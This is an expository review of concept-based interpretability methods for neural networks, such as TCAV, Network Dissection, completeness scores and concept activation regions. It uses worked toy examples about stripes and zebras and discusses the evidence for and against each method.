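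A sparse autoencoder usually has too many components for people to name, so researchers show a language model some texts with a high amount of a component and some with a low amount, and ask what the first group has in common. To test the description, they can have a language model mark which other texts fit it, then compare its answers with the actual amounts. This saves a lot of work, but the language model still describes the components in human words.

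Naming the components therefore brings human definitions back in. In the notation of Kůr and colleagues, the algorithm has found an extractor e, and a name is a claim that e matches some human concept c. Component 1 in the zebra photograph could be "stripes", "zebra hide" or "short fur". ICE and ACE work with one class at a time, so all the examples would be zebras. To tell these names apart, someone has to think of testing the component on other striped things.

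### How much the components leave out

A set of components may make sense and still miss most of what the model does. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a *completeness score*:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance).

A small network is trained to turn the concept values back into activations, and the rest of the original model runs on those to give the accuracy from the concepts alone. Suppose a model sorts animals into 50 equally common classes with 90% accuracy, and the concepts alone give 68%. Chance accuracy is 2%, so the completeness is (68 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.75.

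To show why this is needed, they use a model whose input is m independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is the XOR of all the bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If each bit is a concept, all m together have a completeness of 1. Knowing any m − 1 of them, such as 99 of 100, still leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, as in the earlier three-input case, so their completeness is 0.

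The two-pixel stripe detector is the case m = 2, and a TCAV score would be misleading there. If the concept is "the first pixel is white", making that pixel whiter raises the output for one striped image, (1,0), and lowers it for the other, (0,1). The TCAV score is therefore 0.5, the average for a random direction, although the model can't detect stripes without that pixel. Yeh and colleagues' own importance score, ConceptSHAP, is a Shapley value with completeness as the payoff, and it gives each of the m bits a score of 1/m.

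They also search for concepts that make the score high. For a movie-review classifier, four concepts were enough for a completeness of 0.97. Two were mostly about negative language and two about positive. For an animal classifier, one concept was a grass texture, which was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The score is also useful for concepts that people choose. In a later review, Yeh and colleagues suggest treating a low score as a sign to label more concepts.

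Completeness is hard to compute exactly, because it depends on the best possible way of using the concepts. Kůr and colleagues prove that two easier measurements put a ceiling on what is missing:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

All three errors are root-mean-square averages over the inputs. Reconstruction error is the distance between the real activations and those rebuilt from the components. Fidelity error is how much the output changes when the model runs on the rebuilt activations. Completeness error is the smallest output error that any function of the component amounts could achieve. Running the model on the rebuilt activations is one such function, so completeness error can't exceed fidelity error, which gives the first inequality. L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the activations, which gives the second.

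For example, a new photograph with just one position might have activations (3, 0, 3). The best fit uses 1 of each of the two earlier components, which rebuilds (2, 2, 2) and leaves a remainder of (1, −2, 1), whose length is about 2.45. With the "zebra" weights (1, 0, 0.5), the score is 4.5 from the real activations and 3 from the rebuilt ones, an error of 1.5. The length of the weight vector, L, is about 1.12, so the bound on the error is about 1.12 × 2.45, or 2.74. The bound is loose because the largest part of the remainder, −2, is in a channel with zero weight in the "zebra" score.

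Kůr and colleagues found the same in ResNet-50, where the reconstruction errors were mostly in directions that hardly affect the output. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound at one point in the network and about a tenth at another. In practice, components often preserve the predictions much better than you would expect from the reconstruction error.

None of this guarantees that the components mean anything, as Kůr and colleagues acknowledge. The proof works for any encoder and decoder. One could copy the activations, call each unit a concept and get a reconstruction error of zero. Those "concepts" would be perfectly complete, as would the photograph's 270,000 pixel values, but nobody would understand the classifier any better. When a set is nearly complete but still makes no sense to people, Yeh and colleagues suggest that the network may be relying on concepts that are hard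 to explain.

### Concepts nobody has a word for

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a "sentiment" neuron probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Calling the neuron by the human word hides the difference. They propose new words for machine concepts, which people could learn and combine with ordinary language.

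To show how this might work, they added a word to the vocabulary of Google's language model Gemma and trained only the numbers that represent that word. The word was meant to capture Gemma's own concept of a good answer, so they had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word to favor the high-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in the new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" answers. When asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers.

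This is a small effect. Hewitt and colleagues also explain the new word using an ordinary English one, describing the answers as "effusive". They grant that any concept may be describable in existing words if the description is long enough. Their main reply is that long descriptions are clumsy, as they would be if people had no word for "house" and had to describe one every time. That's a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that the existing ones are too few to explain what models do.

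Chess provides better evidence. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and is much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for directions in its activations that distinguish the line of play it chose from worse ones. They kept a direction only if its example positions could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to find better moves in new positions. This test ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those directions fitted human games too well to count as new.

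Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. With so few players this is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. Some of the new puzzles may have been easier, and the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Still, the result suggests that people can pick up a machine's concept from examples without a name for it.

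Much of what AlphaZero represents is familiar, though. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that the network's activations predict many human chess concepts accurately, even though it was trained without human games. Non-negative factorization also produced several components that people could interpret.

### Whether unfamiliar units explain anything

One objection is that an explanation has to mean something to the person who receives it. A patient who learns that component 17 added 2.0 to their diagnosis can't use that information, even if it is true. The grandmasters did learn from unnamed concepts, but they are among the best players in the world and had worked examples to study. Even Schut and colleagues could describe one of the concepts only roughly, as piece maneuvers that span the board. Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that somebody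 can both use and communicate, and the grandmasters may have been able only to use theirs.

Fel and colleagues tested whether discovered components help ordinary people predict a classifier's answers. When the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations predicted correctly 95.5% of the time by the last session, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. CRAFT did not help when the classifier distinguished two species of fox, where people were right 49.4% of the time with its explanations and 58.8% without any. None of the other methods they tested clearly helped with the foxes either.

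The objection seems right when components are treated as finished explanations, but it's weaker when they are used to decide what to test. Finding the jerseys was useful because someone could recognize them in the group and then check the training photographs. If nobody recognizes a component, the size of its contribution at least shows how much of the prediction is still unexplained.

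## Does a concept occupy one unit, one direction or a larger region?

People who agree that a network represents stripes can still disagree about how much of the network is involved. Achtibat and colleagues explain predictions with single channels, while Kim and colleagues fit a direction across a whole layer. If a single unit represents stripes, switching it off should stop a classifier from using stripes to recognize zebras, but if a hundred units share the concept, switching off one should have little effect, and naming any one of them "striped" would be misleading.

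### Matching single units with labels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for the one-unit view. It uses a probe set of images labeled for 1,197 concepts, from colors to whole scenes. For most types of concept, the labels mark the pixels where the concept appears. The paper then measures how closely each unit's strongest activations overlap with those pixels.

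For each unit, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole probe set. In any one image, the positions above that level make up the unit's region. The score for a unit and a concept is the *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them,

with both areas added up over the images. If the unit's region covers 100 pixels, the labeled region covers 200 and they share 60, the combined area is 240 and the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

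MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the matches in one layer of a network, apparently at an early stage of training. Two units are labeled "striped" (scores of 0.07 and 0.06), four others are labeled "lined" (the best score is 0.17), and at least four are labeled "banded". So at least ten units have labels that someone could reasonably apply to a zebra.

Training seems to line concepts up with single units, but a network can classify just as well when they don't line up. Earlier research had suggested that random weighted combinations of units are as easy to interpret as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the activations of a 256-unit layer, which replaces every unit with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer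 can undo it. In the extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the later layers and got 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

Automatic labels are less reliable for textures than for objects. In the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels overall but only 39% of those for texture units, compared with 96% of the descriptions that people had written for texture units. The method labeled one unit "crosswalk" when people had described it as "horizontal lines". I would therefore not put much weight on a unit just because its automatic label is "striped".

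### How weak are the matches?

Freiesleben argues that the details of this work are much less impressive than the story told about it. The 0.04 threshold is very low, and even the best examples reach only about 0.30. In a ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of the units pass the threshold, and up to 37 of those are labeled "airplane".

These numbers are mostly accurate. The highest-scoring example on the project page for *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, is a unit that responds to trains, with a score of 0.293. The count of 37 probably comes from a chart in the extended paper, which plots how many units detect each kind of object. Bau and colleagues defend the threshold by noting that other values leave the ranking of networks unchanged. That is a reasonable defense for comparing networks, but it doesn't justify calling a unit with a score of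 0.05 a detector.

Still, an IoU of 0.30 is better than it sounds. Two regions of equal size with that score overlap across about 46% of each region. Scores are also limited because a unit's region covers only 0.5% of all positions. If a concept fills 5% of them, even an excellent detector cannot score much above 0.1. A score of 0.04 is also far above chance. For a concept that fills 0.5% of positions, a unit that responded at random would score about 0.0025.

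*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how an IoU can be misleading. One unit in a scene classifier had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. But checking whether the unit's activation passed a threshold was 85.6% accurate at picking out airplanes in photographs from a different dataset, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The unit is well short of a perfect airplane detector, but it is more accurate than most people would expect from an IoU of 0.09.

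Räz reads the dissection results more favorably. The scene classifier had no labels for airplanes, but it learned something like "airplane" because airplanes help it recognize both airfields and hangars. Räz takes this as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, as well as which images belong to which class. A network could learn these relations without representing "airplane" in a single unit. Freiesleben counts Räz among the supporters of the one-unit view, but Räz writes that networks don't represent concepts only in single neurons. He also cites indirect evidence that some representations extend over several consecutive layers.

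### What happens when units are removed

Freiesleben's main objection is that a match with labels satisfies only the first of his two tests for representation. A "striped" unit passes the first test, *coactivation*, if it responds to zebras, tigers and striped shirts. It passes the second, *functional role*, only if removing it changes how stripes affect the "zebra" score.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time by setting their weights to zero, and overall accuracy never fell by more than 1%. Freiesleben reports that the average loss for a class was around 8%, with one extreme case of 50%. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably have little effect on a ResNet's ability to detect airplanes.

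A small drop in overall accuracy does not seem enough to show that a unit is unimportant, because it can hide a large loss in one class. The network tested by Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 365 classes, so a 50-point loss in one class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.14 points if the others were unaffected. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each caused a loss above 10% for at least one class when removed. Removing the ten most informative units for a class did much more damage than removing a single unit, reducing accuracy on that class by over 40% on average, while removing units at random had almost no effect.

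Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on a layer with 512 units. They measured how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from all other scenes, with 50% as chance:

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 kinds of scene, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%. Accuracy on a class therefore depends mostly on about 4% of the layer's units, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every class depends a little on every unit.

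But these experiments don't quite apply Freiesleben's functional test. Bau, Zhu and colleagues chose the units by their importance to "ski resort", not by their labels, and measured how removing them affected "ski resort". To test "snow", they would have to remove the snow units and check whether snow still affects the prediction.

In a network that generates pictures, removing 20 units that matched "tree" got rid of more than half of the tree pixels in its pictures of churches and left other objects intact. Where trees had hidden part of a building, the network filled in the building. This is good evidence that those units function as "tree" in the network, although the effect took 20 units rather than one and some trees remained.

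Freiesleben also points out that networks don't seem to need units that respond to only one class. He cites experiments in which discouraging such units during training sometimes improved accuracy, and encouraging them reduced it.

### Adding up several units

If single units are not enough, one can look for the best combination of units. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) starts from the observation that a layer usually has far fewer units than a complex scene has concepts. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 256 units, and the paper tests 1,189 concepts. If each unit represented only one concept, over 900 concepts would have no unit.

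One study compared the best single unit for each concept with a weighted sum of all the units in a layer, using weights learned for that concept. The weighted sum did at least as well for 76% to 92% of concepts, depending on the layer and the task. For some colors it did up to four times as well.

A weighted sum of units includes any single unit as a special case, so it should perform at least as well given enough examples. When it did worse, the cause was usually a lack of data. In one layer, it did worse for 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training examples.

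The number of units needed is more informative. For marking where an object is, performance peaked at about 16 units, and for materials and parts at about 8. Colors needed 128. Textures such as "striped" have labels only for whole images, so Fong and Vedaldi could test whether an image contained them but not where. On that task, most types of concept stopped improving by about 50 units. "Striped" might therefore take a few dozen units out of 256, though this is a guess from averages over many concepts. (Sixteen has since become a standard choice. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) compares its own concept vectors with three older kinds, which use one unit, 16 units or the whole layer.)

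A single unit could also contribute to several concepts. One unit responded to the torsos of farm animals and was useful for sheep, horses and cows. It may have been detecting a single concept, such as "animal torso", that wasn't in the probe set.

The one-unit view and the combination view overlap. For about 82% of the concepts in the last convolutional layer, units that matched the concept well on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination, so the best single unit is often the largest component of a direction. That unit seems to match the concept better than it does if we look only at the images that activate it most, because on many other images of the same concept it doesn't pass its threshold at all.

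### Units with several meanings

Some units, called *polysemantic* units, respond to things that have no obvious connection. Räz mentions a neuron that mixes cats and cars, and Freiesleben shows one activated most by synthetic images that resemble cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Bau and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that responded to both white ellipsoids and jets, though these look alike.

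Suppose a layer has two units. Stripes in a photograph add (2, 1) to the activations, and grass adds (1, 2). Both units respond to both things, so neither detects only stripes. But the weighted sum 2 × unit 1 − unit 2 is 4 − 1 = 3 for stripes and 2 − 2 = 0 for grass. The main advantage of directions over units is that a direction, here (2, −1), can respond to one concept and ignore another even when every unit responds to both.

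Using one direction to isolate a concept works less neatly when the layer has to hold more concepts. If wheels add (1.5, 1.5), they score 1.5 along the direction (2, −1). A direction ignores grass only if it is a multiple of (2, −1), and ignores wheels only if it is a multiple of (1, −1). No direction is both, so every direction in this layer that responds to stripes also responds to grass or wheels.

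A network may learn mixed units because they let it pack more concepts into a limited space. Räz describes this explanation, which is called the *superposition hypothesis*. The mixing does little harm if the concepts rarely appear together. For example, a striped cart on a lawn would cause problems, but most photographs don't contain that combination.

### Four animals and no line

A direction can also fail when there is no crowding at all. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Here is their case with made-up activations for two units, x₁ and x₂:

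| Animal | (x₁, x₂) | Striped? | Score for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes | x₁ + x₂ |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes | −x₁ − x₂ |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no | x₁ − x₂ |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no | −x₁ + x₂ |

Each class score is 2 for its own animal and 0 or −2 for the others, so a threshold of 1 identifies every class correctly. But no line separates the striped animals (the tiger and the zebra) from the unstriped ones (the lion and the cow). The midpoint of each pair is (0, 0), so a weighted sum that separated the pairs would have to put (0, 0) on both sides of its threshold.

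This is the same obstacle as with the gray row of pixels, now inside the network. Subtracting the unstriped average from the striped one gives (0, 0), which has no direction. The layer still distinguishes striped animals from unstriped ones, since x₁ × x₂ is 1 for the striped animals and −1 for the others, but a weighted sum can't compute that product.

Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that we shouldn't expect anything better in general, because training rewards a network for separating classes, not concepts.

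However, the example depends on having only two units. With a third unit, the four animals need not lie in one plane, and if they don't, a flat boundary can separate any two of them from the other two. Real layers usually have hundreds of units. Whether "striped" is a direction is therefore an empirical question that depends on how training arranged the classes.

### A region instead of a direction

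Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a *concept activation region*, the part of the activation space where examples with the concept are more common than examples without it. They start from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two sets of activations are. A common choice depends only on the distance d between them, such as e^(−d²/2), which is 1 for identical activations and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The *concept density* at a point is

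average similarity to the positive examples − average similarity to the negative examples.

At the tiger's position, the similarity to the tiger is 1 and to the zebra about 0.02, which average 0.51. The similarities to the lion and to the cow are each about 0.14, so the density is 0.51 − 0.14 = 0.37. The density is also 0.37 at the zebra's position, and −0.37 at the lion's and the cow's. The positive region has two separate parts, one around each striped animal.

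Computing this for a new image means comparing it with every example, which gets slow. In practice, the method uses a support vector classifier, which has the same kernel but keeps only the examples that determine the boundary. The corresponding version of the TCAV score, called TCAR, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. In the toy case, it is 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows.

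They compared the two methods on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The region classifiers were substantially more accurate on new examples, and their lead was largest in the later layers. They also compared each method's scores with the true share of each class that has the concept, according to human labels:

| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
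|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV linked American crows with yellow wings, for example, which they don't have.

The accuracy results are decent evidence that many concepts are not simply directions in these networks. The correlations are less convincing. TCAR counts how many images of a class fall in the concept's region, without using the class score, so it naturally tracks how common the concept is. TCAV measures whether the class score would rise if the activations moved toward the concept, and there is no reason for that to match the concept's frequency.

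A flexible classifier might also achieve high accuracy partly by computing the concept itself, which is mostly not a concern with a linear one. For example, with a narrow enough kernel, it could separate the two striped rows of four pixels from the gray one using only the raw pixels.

In their medical example, Crabbé and van der Schaar used classifiers with a linear kernel, so the regions had flat boundaries. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using data on 171,942 men, and then tested whether the classifiers could identify the five grades that doctors use, which were not among the network's inputs. The classifiers identified them with 90% to 100% accuracy, so directions were good enough, at least in that network.

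### Following a curved concept

A region has no single direction in which the concept increases, so it can't provide a TCAV-style sensitivity. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) solves this by letting the direction vary from one input to the next. Let g(x) be the value of the concept and f(x) the class score, both as functions of the activations x. The method measures how much f changes per unit change in g.

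Many small steps raise g by the same amount t. The shortest one goes along the gradient of g:

step = t × ∇g / ‖∇g‖².

It raises g by ∇g · step = t × (∇g · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖² = t, as intended. The same step changes f by ∇f · step = t × (∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖². Dividing the change in f by the change in g gives the *concept gradient*:

CG = ∇g · ∇f / ‖∇g‖².

If g is a weighted sum, ∇g is the same everywhere and points along the CAV. The formula then gives the TCAV sensitivity divided by the length of the weight vector. Dividing by a length doesn't change the sign, so the TCAV score stays the same.

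For the detector of stripes two pixels wide, g is curved because it adds the squares of two filter responses, g = x₁² + x₂². The four possible positions of the stripes give responses of (2, 0), (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (0, 2), which lie on a circle around gray at (0, 0). Suppose the "zebra" score is f = 3g. Each unit increase in g adds 3 to the score, so a good measure of the concept's effect should return 3.

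The gradients are ∇g = (2x₁, 2x₂) and ∇f = (6x₁, 6x₂), which gives

CG = (12x₁² + 12x₂²) / (4x₁² + 4x₂²) = 3

at every point except (0, 0), where both gradients are zero. At (2, 0), for example, it is 48/16.

For a fixed direction such as (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivities for the four striped rows are 9.6, −7.2, −9.6 and 7.2. Two of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, the same as for a concept with no effect. Any other direction also gives 0.5 if none of the sensitivities is zero, because each row has an opposite row whose sensitivity has the opposite sign. TCAV therefore fails to detect the effect of stripes, even though the class score depends only on them.

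In practice nobody has a formula for g, so Bai and colleagues make a copy of the classifier and retrain some of its layers to predict the concepts. They tested this on two concepts that were sine functions of the inputs, where they knew the right answer. Their method's average squared error was about a tenth of the lowest that CAVs achieved.

They also tested the method on birds with 112 concepts. For each photograph, they ranked the concepts by importance and counted how many of those actually present were in the top 30:

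| Network | Concept gradient | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 98.2% | 73.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 61.5% |
| VGG16 | 97.6% | 72.2% |

(The paper's introduction mentions a gap of only 6%, which doesn't match these results.)

Dividing by ‖∇g‖² made almost no difference to the bird results. Without it, the figure for Inception v3 was still 98.2%. So the gain comes from letting g be nonlinear. As with TCAR, though, a method scores well on this test by ranking highly the concepts present in the picture, even though the classifier may not use them. The retrained copy is also a new network, and Bai and colleagues warn that it may predict a concept from information that the original classifier doesn't use.

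### Concepts that need several dimensions

On the circle of striped rows, distance from the center represents how striped a row is, and position around the circle represents where its stripes fall. Stripe position is a *multi-dimensional* concept because describing it properly takes two coordinates.

The tilt of a zebra's stripes also fits a circle better than a line. Stripes tilted by 1 degree look almost the same as stripes tilted by 179 degrees, and a circle places them next to each other, whereas a line from 0 to 180 would place them at opposite ends. But any single direction across the circle gives the same value to pairs of different tilts, so a CAV for "tilt" could not distinguish them.

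A circle causes a different problem for a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations with many separate directions. Suppose the autoencoder has one component for each of the four stripe positions. Sliding the stripes by half a pixel gives the row (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), with filter responses of (1, −1). The autoencoder can rebuild these responses from two components, using 1 of each, for a penalty of 2λ. A new component pointing along (1, −1) would need an amount of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favors adding this component if there is room, and then more for other in-between positions.

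This is one way an autoencoder can split a concept across several components, which is known as *component splitting*. The autoencoder would have many components for stripes, each for a slightly different position, and their number would depend mostly on its size. The ten or more units with labels like "striped", "lined" and "banded" may be a similar case, or they may detect different textures, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

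### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would apply Freiesleben's functional test to parts of a network of different sizes. Researchers could take pairs of photographs that differ only in their stripes, such as a zebra and the same zebra with a plain coat, and measure how much the stripes raise the "zebra" score. They would then disable a unit, a direction or a larger set of directions and measure again. The concept occupies the smallest part whose removal cancels the effect of stripes without changing the effects of manes and grass. Removing random parts of the same size would serve as a control.

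The toy cases show that the results could differ clearly. In the layer with neurons A and B, the class score uses A + B, so removing the direction (1, 1) is enough. On the circle, removing x₁ makes two of the striped rows look gray but leaves the other two unchanged, so both dimensions must be removed.

For the four animals, removing x₁ erases stripes but also makes tigers identical to cows and zebras identical to lions. Removing stripes from that layer always loses other information, so it would be misleading to say that they have a separate location there.

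The answer may also vary by layer, since different layers can classify different inputs as "striped". Current evidence is against one unit per concept and fairly good for small groups of units. A direction is often a reasonable approximation to such a group, but the results for birds and heartbeats suggest that it regularly misses something. None of these experiments removed "striped" itself and measured the effect on "zebra".

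## Do examples and labels fix the concept people meant?

Every method of looking for "striped" in a unit, direction or region of a network starts from a *probe set* of examples with the concept and examples without it. People choose these examples to express what they mean by "striped". If the examples also fit other concepts, the method may find one of those instead and wrongly label it "striped".

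### Many concepts fit the same examples

A finite set of examples always fits more than one concept. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) points out that a collection of pictures labeled "kitchen" could just as well represent "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". To rule out those concepts, the collection would have to cover everything that varies from one kitchen to another, including outdoor kitchens and kitchens in unusual shapes, materials and lighting.

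There are 16 possible rows of four black or white pixels. Suppose a probe set has two positive examples, (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1), and four negative ones, (0,0,0,0), (1,1,1,1), (1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1). Each of the other ten rows could be positive or negative, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 yes-or-no concepts agree with the probe set. One is "stripes one pixel wide". Another is "half white", which also accepts (1,1,0,0).

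People rarely notice this, because most of the 1,024 concepts are groupings that nobody would think of. A linear classifier on a network's activations can't express many of them either. But the ones it can express depend on what the network learned, and they may not match the groupings people find natural.

The same problem affects names that people give to parts of a network. Räz writes that what we see as a plane may be "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" to a network. He connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that pointing at things does not settle what a word refers to. Räz suggests looking for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses. Agreement between them would make the result more believable without proving it.

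### Changing the probe set

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two probe sets to explain the same network, which sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both have labels for objects and their parts.

Their simplest explanation was a weighted list of concepts that predicted the network's answer. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road with Pascal.

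They also labeled single units with the method of *Network Dissection*. With both probe sets, 123 units passed its threshold of 0.04. The main text counts 60 units with very different labels, but the supplement to *Overlooked Factors*, which lists them all, counts 69. Here are four of the 123, with their overlap scores:

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | Very different? |
|---|---|---|---|
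| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) | no |
| 172 | car (0.06) | bus (0.10) | yes |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) | yes |
| 384 | washer (0.04) | bicycle (0.20) | yes |

The count depends partly on judgment. "Car" and "bus" are similar, and borderline cases like this may be why the two totals differ. Unit 384 might respond to round things, such as the door of a washing machine and the wheels of a bicycle. It is harder to see what "pool table" and "horse" have in common.

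The supplement reports that only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both of their labels, which suggests that most of them are not simply polysemantic. This check is weaker than it looks, because nine units labeled "bus" with Pascal scored exactly 0 for "bus" on ADE20k, probably due to ADE20k's label for a bus being "autobus".

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted CAVs for 32 concepts on each probe set and compared the two sets of CAVs by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was below 0.1, only slightly higher than one would expect from random directions in a layer of this size. Yet both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, ranking a photograph with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

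Two very different directions can both identify a concept accurately when units rise and fall together. Suppose two units always have equal activations, high for striped pictures and low for all others. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but they recognize stripes equally well. If the gradient of the "zebra" score for a zebra photograph is (1, −1), the sensitivity is 1 along the first direction and −1 along the second. Stripes then seem to raise the score if the probe set produces the first direction and lower it if the probe set produces the second.

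The Pascal and ADE20k image collections differ in what they show. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe set that resembles the network's training data.

To test how well a probe set can recover a network's answers, researchers reset the network's last layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original answers. The retrained network matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. The match was 89.3% for a bird classifier whose probe images came from the same dataset as its training images. A few dozen concept labels are unlikely to do better than the network's own activations did. The researchers tested each explanation method on only one network, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain.

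### Concepts harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognizes those objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by measuring how well a linear classifier could learn each concept from a standard network's activations. They used average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the true cases above the others.

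The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are used to explain. For birds, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five main concepts in its explanation, which ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet".

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This seems too strong, because several weak clues can add up to a reliable answer. If five independent clues are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 94% of the time. The comparison also favors the classes, because the networks were trained to predict them and not the concepts. Still, these results give good reason to doubt an explanation that depends on a concept the network can barely detect. For example, one explanation of "kasbah", a kind of citadel,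 included "bottle rack", which scored 4.2%.

### Red triangles

Nobody knows for certain which concepts a network uses when it processes photographs. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues made this easier to work out by building *Elements*, a set of synthetic images. Each image contains several small objects, and each object has a shape, color, texture, size, brightness and position, plus a seventh property that shifts the texture. The researchers decide which combinations can occur and what defines each class. To recognize "striped triangles", for example, a network must find stripes and a triangle in the same object, so it can't succeed just by detecting stripes somewhere in the image.

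They trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, every combination of color, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles were red, but triangles could also be other colors. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar in the first version and were slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. This is called *entanglement*, where a direction found for one concept also responds to another.

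Entanglement can make an irrelevant concept look important. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers for the class "striped triangles". In the second, "red" also had high scores, although color had nothing to do with the class.

For example, this can happen in a layer with two units. Suppose the first unit is 1 for a triangle and 0 for anything else, and the second is 1 for red and 0 for other colors. Among random objects, 40% are triangles and 10% are red. The class score is 3 × the first unit, so it ignores color.

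| | Average of red examples | Average of random examples | Difference | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and shape independent | (0.4, 1) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0, 0.9) | 0 |
| Only triangles are red | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.9) | 1.8 |

The sensitivities use the difference as the direction, without scaling it to length 1. In the second row, the sensitivity is positive for every image, so "red" gets a TCAV score of 1. The layer represents color and shape separately, but the probe set mixes them. Comparing red triangles with triangles of other colors would fix this, since the difference would be (0, 1) and the sensitivity would be 0, but the third version of Elements has no such triangles.

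The test set had 5,000 images, and the network recognized all 2,374 that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues infer from this that it probably did not use "red". Perfect accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but it may still have treated red as weak evidence for a triangle, which would have been reasonable in that data. Even a tiny effect of that kind would raise the TCAV score.

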